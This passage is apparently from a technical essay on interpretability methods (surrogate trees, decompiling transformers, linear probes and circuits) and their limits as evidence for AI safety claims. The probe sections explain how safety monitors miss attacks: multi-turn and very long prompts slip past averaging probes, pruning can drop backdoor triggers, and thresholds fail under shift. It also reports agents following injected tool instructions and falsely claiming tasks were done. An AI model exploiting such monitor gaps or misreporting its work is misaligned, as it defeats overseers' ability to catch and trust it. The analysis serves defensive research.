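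TREPAN's m-of-n tests enlarge the language of decision trees. "At least 5 of these 9 conditions" is one test, but a tree that checks the conditions one by one needs 252 leaves to express it. On the promoter task, Craven found that trees with a single m-of-n test had higher fidelity than much larger trees restricted to single-feature tests.

A tree needs more leaves to approximate a diagonal boundary when the network has more inputs. If the network adds up ten numbers, halving the disagreement by using finer splits takes roughly 2⁹, or 512, times as many leaves. A tree for a large network can easily grow too big to read before it is accurate.

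The errors in the square all lie along the boundary, so the disagreement rate depends heavily on the share of inputs that fall near it. With 500 leaves, the tree is wrong on 0.1% of the square but on about a quarter of the points within a vertical distance of 0.002 from the diagonal. Someone looking for inputs that barely get past a network's refusals would be sampling from a similar band.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) argue that ordinary trees fit modern models poorly because their splits are rigid. They start from an ordinary tree, replace its hard thresholds with gradual ones, and adjust all the splits together to match the network near one input. They report consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates achieve, and argue that a reader can still trace a path through the tree. They measure fidelity by R², the share of the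 variation in the network's outputs around that input that the surrogate reproduces, so their scores aren't comparable with TREPAN's percentages. If the network gives a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives 0.49, they predict different classes, but the difference may hardly affect R².

### Trees that match exactly

A decision tree can match some models exactly. A tree ensemble is a set of trees that vote, and *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) constructs the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the ensemble on every possible input. The thresholds in the ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and the vote is constant inside each box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small blocks of boxes and combines these into trees for larger blocks, until it has covered the whole space.

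Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on ensembles of ten small trees for six data sets. The ten trees together had 51 leaves on average. The single trees had 567 when the algorithm minimised depth, and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. They then pruned the 567-leaf trees by removing every split that had no training example on one side, which left an average of 33 leaves. So over nine-tenths of the leaves had covered inputs unlike any in the training data. Some of those inputs are impossible, such as a pregnant man, but others may only be rare. Pruning changed average accuracy only from 0.804 to 0.803. But the pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to agree with the ensemble, and their accuracy doesn't show how often they disagree with it.

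Checking a guarantee can be as hard as constructing the tree. One can quickly compare two single trees by checking every pair of leaves, one from each tree, for an input that reaches both and gets different answers. With an ensemble, one may have to consider a leaf from every tree at once, and ten trees with eight leaves each allow over a billion combinations. Vidal and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Their algorithm took an average of 6.7 seconds to minimise depth on these small problems, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

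One compromise is to require an exact match only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe two 2026 methods that do this when shrinking ensembles. The first guarantees identical outputs only in regions that resemble the data, and the second adds the condition that the original ensemble is confident. This makes the result smaller, but the guarantee no longer covers unusual inputs or, in the second method, inputs on which the original ensemble is unsure, and a safety claim may need it most in those cases.

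A decision tree can reproduce a neural network exactly. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) turns each unit into a test of whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and puts a linear formula at each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. These tests come from the network's own units, unlike TREPAN's.

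For a very small network, the tree can show where the network goes wrong. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x². Its tree had 16 leaves, but only five remained after removing those that no input could reach because the tests leading to them contradicted each other. The thresholds were not symmetric around zero, so the network had missed the symmetry of the curve. The network's outermost pieces were straight lines, so its errors must grow as x moves further from zero.

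The exact tree can be very large because each hidden unit adds a level and doubles the number of leaves, so 64 units give 2⁶⁴ leaves, or about 18 billion billion. When the network has few inputs, most of these leaves are unreachable because their tests contradict one another. With two inputs, for example, 64 lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, every leaf may be reachable. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves if its tests may use weighted sums, so the growth is not only a result of the translation method. Aytekin notes that the exact tree is infinitely wide for networks with smooth activation functions.

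Even a single test in such a tree may be a weighted sum of thousands of pixels. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) concede that their exact trees may be too complex to understand, and that image tasks may still be too large for their faster algorithm. They use the trees to calculate how much each input feature matters, not as explanations for people to read. In cases where they knew the right answer in advance, their method gave it but LIME, SHAP and other common methods did not.

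## Recovering a program from a network's weights

An exact decision tree for a large network is too big to read, partly because a tree can't reuse a step. A tree that finds the most frequent character in a string has to test each position separately, so longer strings need more tests. A program can apply one step at every position, so a few lines may cover strings of any length. The methods in this section also build the program from the network's weights, while TREPAN uses only the network's outputs. A program built this way might follow the same steps as the network.

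### From weights to sixteen million lines

Huang and colleagues translate small transformers into a programming language they call D-RASP. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each position of its input. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the list at each position separately. D-RASP has four operations that mirror these parts:

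- `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one;
- `aggregate` averages values from the earlier positions, using those scores as weights;
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position;
- `project` turns the results into scores for the possible next tokens.

A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. One extracted program copies a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. It first stores the previous number at each position. To continue the copy after 23, it finds the position where the stored number is 23. The token at that position is 6, so it outputs 6.

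The translation is exact under an assumption about layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations x throughout a transformer:

γ · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β

Training fixes γ and β, but the standard deviation changes with the input and depends on every number in x. This makes it impossible to separate one attention head's contribution from the others'. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation. Each contribution then passes through the step independently, and the program can keep a separate variable for every route information takes through the network. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the program's output always matches the network's.

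Following every route makes the program very long. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which turns 2 variables into 10. The MLP doubles these to 20, and every further layer multiplies the number by ten. Each head also compares the variables in pairs. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines for these comparisons. They make up most of the 16,201,616 lines in the translation of the network that finds the most frequent character. Huang and colleagues calculated this length from a formula and did not write the program out. Their figure also assumes that every MLP splits into pieces with one input each, which is an approximation. Without the splitting, the same formula gives 331,700 lines.

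### Cutting the program down

The next step removes whatever the outputs don't need. It resembles the pruning of circuits, which a later section covers. A training procedure decides which connections to keep by minimising

(average KL divergence from the network) + λ × (number of connections kept)

The procedure replaces each connection it cuts with a constant, and also learns the constants that stand in for layer normalization. A larger λ gives a shorter program. The procedure starts by pruning whole groups of lines, so it never has to handle the full program.

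Named operations could replace only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. A reader has to interpret the rest from plots of their contents.

This reduced the 16,201,616 lines to three. Huang and colleagues also trained ten smaller networks, from different random starting points, to find the most frequent character. All ten gave the same program, even though pruning had kept seven different sets of connections. This suggests that the program describes something the networks share rather than an accident of pruning.

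The method's success depended largely on whether a network could handle longer inputs than those it was trained on. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. Networks generalised to the longer inputs on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and the method recovered programs for all 8. Huang and colleagues also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "every bracket is closed". Networks generalised on 14 of these, and the method recovered programs for 9 of the 14. On both kinds of task, it recovered no programs from networks that failed to generalise.

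The other five generalising networks needed real layer normalization, including one that recognises brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so its failure at depth three doesn't show that the task has no short program.

Huang and colleagues take the link with generalisation to show that transformers that generalise tend to be more interpretable. That is plausible, but their test is also harder for networks that don't generalise, because a program must match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens and so has to reproduce its mistakes on long inputs. They checked this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the networks became decompilable and three did not. The three new programs stop matching on longer inputs, so they can't explain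 why the networks fail there, which is where a safety claim most needs an explanation.

The link between generalising and being decompilable also has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different starting points, the method decompiled at least three that had not generalised and failed to decompile at least three that had.

### What a 90% match leaves out

Huang and colleagues say they chose their 90% threshold for a "causally faithful" program by common sense. The threshold is demanding for long outputs because every token has to match. If errors at different positions were independent, matching 90% of 50-token outputs would require 99.8% agreement on each token. However, they also use the 90% test to decide whether the assumption about layer normalization holds. A translation that is exact in theory may therefore disagree with the network on up to 10%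 of sequences before any pruning.

From the programs that different values of λ produce, Huang and colleagues choose the shortest one that still reaches 90%. This favours programs close to the threshold, and the average match after the first round of pruning is 93%. Replacing matrices with simpler contents can then raise or lower the match:

| What the network does | Lines in final program | Match after pruning | Final match |
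|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the most frequent character | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Recognises brackets up to 4 deep | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Sorts integers | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Takes three interleaved majority votes (4 layers) | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Takes three interleaved majority votes (2 layers) | about 20 | 92% | 80% |
| Counts from one number to another (1 layer) | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Counts from one number to another (2 layers) | 11 | 94% | 86% |
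| Recognises brackets up to 12 deep | 14 | 92% | 99% |

Two of these final programs are below 90%, although Huang and colleagues include them among their decompiled programs. The two majority-vote networks do the same task, but the 7-line program matches its network much better than the one of about 20 lines matches its own. A longer program may reflect a messier network rather than a more careful explanation.

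The final match can also rise because the program gets better at the task, which has little to do with explaining the network. Huang and colleagues simplify the leftover matrices by training them on the original task, and use the match with the network only to decide when to stop. For brackets up to 12 deep, the later steps raised the share of strings the program handles correctly from 92% to 100%. Because the network is nearly perfect, this also improved the match. If a network made systematic mistakes, training on the right answers would tend to make the program match it less closely.

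A program that matches a network on 90% of inputs can still give a rough estimate of the network's average behaviour. It can also serve as a hypothesis about how the network works, and researchers can test its steps by intervening on the network. But it can't show that the network rarely fails, because the network could fail on all of the other 10% of inputs.

The disagreements could be scattered, or they could all have one cause. If the test inputs are spread evenly over lengths from 1 to 150 tokens, a program that is wrong on every input longer than 135 tokens can still pass.

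Pruning also tends to remove the parts of a network that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose a connection matters on a share ε of inputs, and cutting it adds k to the KL divergence on each of them. Keeping the connection costs λ and cutting it costs ε × k, so the procedure has a reason to cut it whenever

ε × k < λ

If the connection matters on one input in a million, k must be a million times larger than λ for pruning to keep it. The procedure may never run on such an input. The first pruning stage has at most 5,000 steps and uses ten different inputs in each, for a total of 50,000. The chance that these include a one-in-a-million input is about 5%. A hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave is the kind of mechanism that would disappear from the program while the match accuracy stayed high.

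A program also describes only one version of a network. Huang and colleagues decompiled a string-copying network at two points in its training where its accuracy was almost the same. The earlier program compares pairs of neighbouring symbols by adding two scores. The later one combines three symbols into a single variable and compares these variables. Anyone who relies on an extracted program would therefore need to repeat the extraction after further training, even if the network's behaviour seems unchanged.

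All of these networks learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data vary so much. They suggest that such a model may contain small programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

### Programs read from AI-written networks

Some networks are much easier to decompile. In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network has 600 inputs describing a 10-by-10 board, two hidden layers of 32 units, and 20,486 weights.

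They then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to independently translate the network into Python. Both models had the weights and the game's source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each took about six minutes or less. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, which is strong evidence but not proof that they match it in every state. A later section calculates what rate of disagreement such a result rules out.

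The two programs also agree about how the network plays. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither program uses the bricks, because neither analysis found a connection from them to the rest of the network. A missing connection is better evidence than fidelity that a network doesn't use a feature, because an unconnected input can't affect the output.

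Goworek and colleagues repeated the exercise with three weaker AI-written networks. The programs again matched the networks in every tested game state and reproduced their mistakes. The programs for Astra's network also match it on boards that could never occur in the game, but those for Opus 5.5's network match it exactly only on possible boards.

The size of the weights explains the difference. The units that decide the move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, while those in Opus 5.5's network have weights of about 3. A unit with input x and weight w might output 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), which follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a weight of 200, inputs of 0.5 and 1 both give an output of 1 to more than 40 decimal places, so "on" describes the unit completely. With a weight of 3, the same inputs give 0.82 and 0.95. An if-then rule can still be exact for the few input values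 that occur in real games, but an impossible board, such as one with two balls, may produce a value between those values. This doesn't affect a claim about normal play, but it would matter if a faulty sensor could feed the network an impossible board.

Astra's network is also sparse. Only 815 of its weights (4%) are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. A reader can work out what each unit computes by looking at a few large weights. In a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are non-zero and their median size is 0.08, so each first-layer unit adds up hundreds of small terms. Many of these terms may matter together, although none matters much alone.

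Another, more basic reason is that the language models appear to have planned a strategy first and then chosen weights to carry it out, so the program existed before the network did. A trained network may have no such program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, the networks it wrote averaged 50% accuracy. A trained network of the same shape reached 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%.

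Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to describe trained networks from their weights alone, without tools, though they don't report a similar decompilation of one. For three new games, it worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it didn't detect that the player must choose a particular action to hit a mole. It also examined small language models that the researchers had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. It picked out the poisoned model from a pair in all 10 runs when the poisoning had lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came after training, but it never found the keyword. The study took three days. The same language models wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

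### Training a network to become a program

A developer can also make a trained network easier to decompile by restricting its design. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a design called the Discrete Transformer. It keeps the output of each part as a separate number, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the outputs together, so different pieces of information overlap in the same numbers. Each attention head in the Discrete Transformer copies a number from one earlier position, and each arithmetic unit normally reads only two numbers. Early in training, each head or unit can blend several options, but training gradually forces it to use only one.

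The extraction then handles each part separately. For an attention head, it checks whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For an arithmetic unit, it searches for a formula that fits the unit's recorded inputs and outputs. One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. After simplification, its program was

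y = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are the two bits. This gives 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, as it should.

The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their accuracy on the other four was 0.99, 0.98, 0.67 and 0.02. These figures don't measure the programs' fidelity to the networks.

The restricted design limits what a network can compute. Because each part handles so little information, combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input grows. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the bit task that depends on three bits, networks with two inputs per arithmetic unit had a typical error of 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering one half. Networks with three inputs per unit solved it, but allowing more inputs can also make the formulas harder to find. Most of their experiments used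 sequences of only ten tokens, and they left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes.

Restricting a network doesn't guarantee a short program, either. When Zhang and colleagues gave a network more parts than it needed, several parts learned the same step, and a program for adding two numbers grew to 78 lines. Adding a penalty during training cut the program to 22 lines.

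The Discrete Transformer can't explain an already trained network. A developer would have to train a Discrete Transformer from scratch and use it in place of the existing network, much as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. That may be practical for a small, well-defined task, but replacing a language model would mean adopting a design that Zhang and colleagues have tested only on small networks and simple algorithms.

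## Reading a property off a network with a linear probe

A developer who can't translate a language model into a short program can still test whether its activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which adds little computation because it reuses activations the network already produces. Google and Anthropic have both tried probes as monitors for their models.

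### Training a probe

On an input x, one layer of the network produces a list of activations, h(x). The probe turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w · h(x) is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the S-shaped curve from the previous section. Each training example has a label z, which is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only w and b to minimise

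average of −[ z · log p(x) + (1 − z) · log(1 − p(x)) ]

The training loss penalises confident mistakes most. A monitor raises an alarm when p(x) is above a threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. A text has activations at every token, so the probe needs a way to combine them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way, which is to average w · h over all the tokens.

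A linear probe is a surrogate for one internal variable, not the whole network. It needs the network's activations as input, and it doesn't predict what the network will do with the property.

A probe can therefore disagree with the label, with the network's output, or with what the network uses. Suppose a probe for harmful requests on the chatbot from the first section flags the requests about the bomb, the poison, the coded weapon recipe and the longbow. On ordinary traffic it disagrees with the correct labels on 8% of requests, all about longbows. It disagrees with the chatbot's decisions to refuse on 13%, because the chatbot answers the coded recipe requests as well as the longbow ones. The extra 5% is a defect if the probe is meant to explain the refusals, but it is the main reason to have a probe if the aim is to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Neither figure shows whether the chatbot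 bases its refusals on the information the probe reads.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Given enough examples, such a probe can recognise individual words and memorise their usual tags. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can do well on this control task only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

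| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can memorise nearly anything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

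*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task of this kind doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A better control targets the shortcut that the researchers are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive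 example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network instead of the labels. The test fits a probe to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The first experiment probed BERT, another early language model, for whether film reviews were favourable. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network can do well because it still gives each word its own list of numbers, and the probe can learn which lists belong to words like "terrible". However, the later layers showed a rising trend, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

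For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The third experiment probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Here the random copies had random weights everywhere except in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, which were kept from the trained model. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layer their score was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies. So the model's layers learn something about geography, but comparing the probe with guessing would have made them seem responsible for information that was already in the embeddings.

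A claim that the network computes a property needs a comparison with a probe trained on the same network with random weights. A probe used only as a monitor doesn't need this comparison, because it can work well on information that was already in the input, although a keyword filter might then do the same job.

### Whether the network uses the property

A trained network may carry information that its later steps ignore. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing the information and checking whether the network got worse. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting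 any directions may do damage, so for comparison they also tested BERT with the same number of random directions deleted instead.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
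| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Across six properties, the accuracy of a probe did not predict how much BERT depended on the property. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. The most accurate of the six probes identified names, and removing that information lowered BERT's score by only 11 points.

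Removing a property can take out too much or too little. Removing detailed parts of speech took out 585 directions, which may well have carried other information. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the part of speech back to the model and retraining the final step, which restored accuracy to 92.7%. When they did the same for grammatical relations between words, accuracy did not fully recover, so that removal had taken out more than intended. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one point.

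A second way to test use is steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B: training a probe, as described above, and subtracting the average activation without the property from the average with it. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, the trained probe detected the property better, but the difference of averages steered the model better. For sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed. The direction that best detects a property therefore may not be the one that best changes the model's behaviour. Someone who relies on a deception probe to explain why a model lied needs to test that particular direction by steering with it or removing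 it.

### A close fit to the network's output

A linear surrogate can also imitate the network's output directly, using the inputs instead of the activations. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well this works with a linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

Here g is the linear function that best fits the network f. The score is an R², so it is 1 when g reproduces f exactly.

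On medical insurance data, the linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions (λ = 0.92). But its R² with the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to the costs. The network explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the regression did, and the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed could contain most of that gain. That wouldn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the regression, which is also linear. The surrogate probably did worse because it was fitted to the network's predictions and copied some of the network's errors.

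The same thing can happen under distribution shift. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices from data on the middle 80% of incomes. The score was about 0.65 both in that range and among the top 10%. The network predicted prices much better than its surrogate in the middle range, but worse than the surrogate among the top incomes, because its error nearly doubled there. A high λ can support the claim that a surrogate roughly matches the network's outputs, but not that it has captured what makes the network predict well.

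### Probes as monitors

A monitor needs to catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 6% of safe inputs score higher than every hazard, and every hazard scores higher than the remaining 94%. The AUROC is 0.94, but if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of safe inputs, the threshold has to be above every hazard's score, so the monitor misses all of them.

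*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real case like this. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases, and so labels the test insufficient. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text did better, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% false-alarm setting.

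Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report how steeply detection can depend on the threshold. They probed for false claims in agents' reports to users, such as saying that emails had been deleted when none had. The AUROC was 0.979, but there were only 37 positive cases:

| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

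The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the agents' transcripts. The result is therefore evidence that one model's activations can help detect another model's false reports. It does not show that the probe detected an intention to deceive inside Gemini.

The false-alarm rates in the table are per turn, and agents in this study took 16 turns on average. Repeated checks compound the problem. If each check of a safe task has a false-alarm rate q, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

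1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%.

Kramár and colleagues used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, but not on very long prompts, and all the test sets differed from the training data. The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, a linear probe that takes the maximum of a running average, and the probe they selected for further experiments. The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes the highest score in any ten-token window.

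| Test | Average | Running average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless conversations about security | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% |
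| Missed: very long attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |

Averaging token scores fails on very long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. Suppose each attack token scores +5 and each harmless token −1. An attack of 500 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of +2, but in a prompt of 900,000 the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. The running average fixes this but also reacts to any short stretch of harmless text that resembles an attack. The selected probe is a reasonable compromise, although it still misses a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

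Other changes in the data can also make a threshold less reliable. In Gao's test with the Qwen agent, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, much as the chatbot's rule refuses the longbow question.

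Changing the model can matter less, at least when the new model is derived from the old one. In the same study, probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two successors, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Transfer between less closely related models may be harder. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on the model they monitored caught 86.0% and 68.6% of positives on two datasets at a 10% false-alarm rate. Probes transferred from another model without calibration caught only 55.4% and 47.7%.

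### One hazard in 100,000 requests

Even if a probe's false-alarm rate stays the same in deployment, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, and one in 100,000 is hazardous. Its probe catches 90% of the hazardous requests and has a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 99,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,899,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

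Only one alarm in about 1,100 is real. Catching all 100 hazards would improve that only to about one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The probe is right on 99% of requests, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.999%.

A company can still use such a probe to decide which requests should get a check that takes more compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month, without letting it affect users. A linear probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared over 99% of what the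 probe had flagged. At these rates, 10 million requests would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were hazardous, at most one refusal in 50 would be correct.

The second stage can't catch a hazard that the probe doesn't pass on. In the example, about 9.9 million requests raise no alarm, and 10 of them are hazards, or one in 990,000. A request that raises no alarm is therefore about ten times less likely to be a hazard than an average request. But this holds only if the probe detects 90% of the hazards that actually arrive. If they were all attacks spread over several turns, and the probe missed 63% of them as the averaging probe for Gemini did, about one in 157,000 requests without an alarm would be a hazard. If they were all hidden in very long prompts, the rate would still be about one in 100,000, and the company would learn almost nothing from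 the absence of an alarm.

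## Isolating a sparse circuit

A probe can show that a network carries some information, but not which components turn that information into an output. In circuit discovery, researchers look for those components by switching off parts of the network and keeping only the parts a behaviour needs.

### Choose a task, ablate, keep what matters

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) divides the work into three steps. The first is to choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, and pick a metric for how strongly the network shows it. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual metric for this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A logit difference of 3 makes "Mary" e³, or about 20, times as likely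 as "John".

The second step is to draw the network as a graph. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each takes the outputs of earlier components as input, and these connections give the graph about 32,000 edges.

The third step is to prune the graph. Each prompt has a corrupted version, which might swap the names so that the right answer changes. To test a circuit, researchers run the network on the original prompt but overwrite every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. If the metric hardly changes, the behaviour didn't need those edges. Some methods test edges one at a time, while faster ones estimate each edge's effect from gradients and keep the edges with the largest estimates.

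Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, scores a circuit by how much of the gap between the two runs it recovers:

F = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted))

Here Y is the metric. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If a circuit's logit difference is 2.8, its score is (2.8 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.9. The whole network scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

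Circuit researchers call this score "faithfulness", although it compares outputs and gives little evidence of how the network computes them. It can also differ from fidelity, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on each of ten prompts and the corrupted runs give 0. A circuit that gives 5 on eight prompts and −2 on the other two averages 3.6, so it scores 90%. But it gives the other name the higher logit on those two prompts, so its fidelity is 80%.

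### The indirect-object circuit

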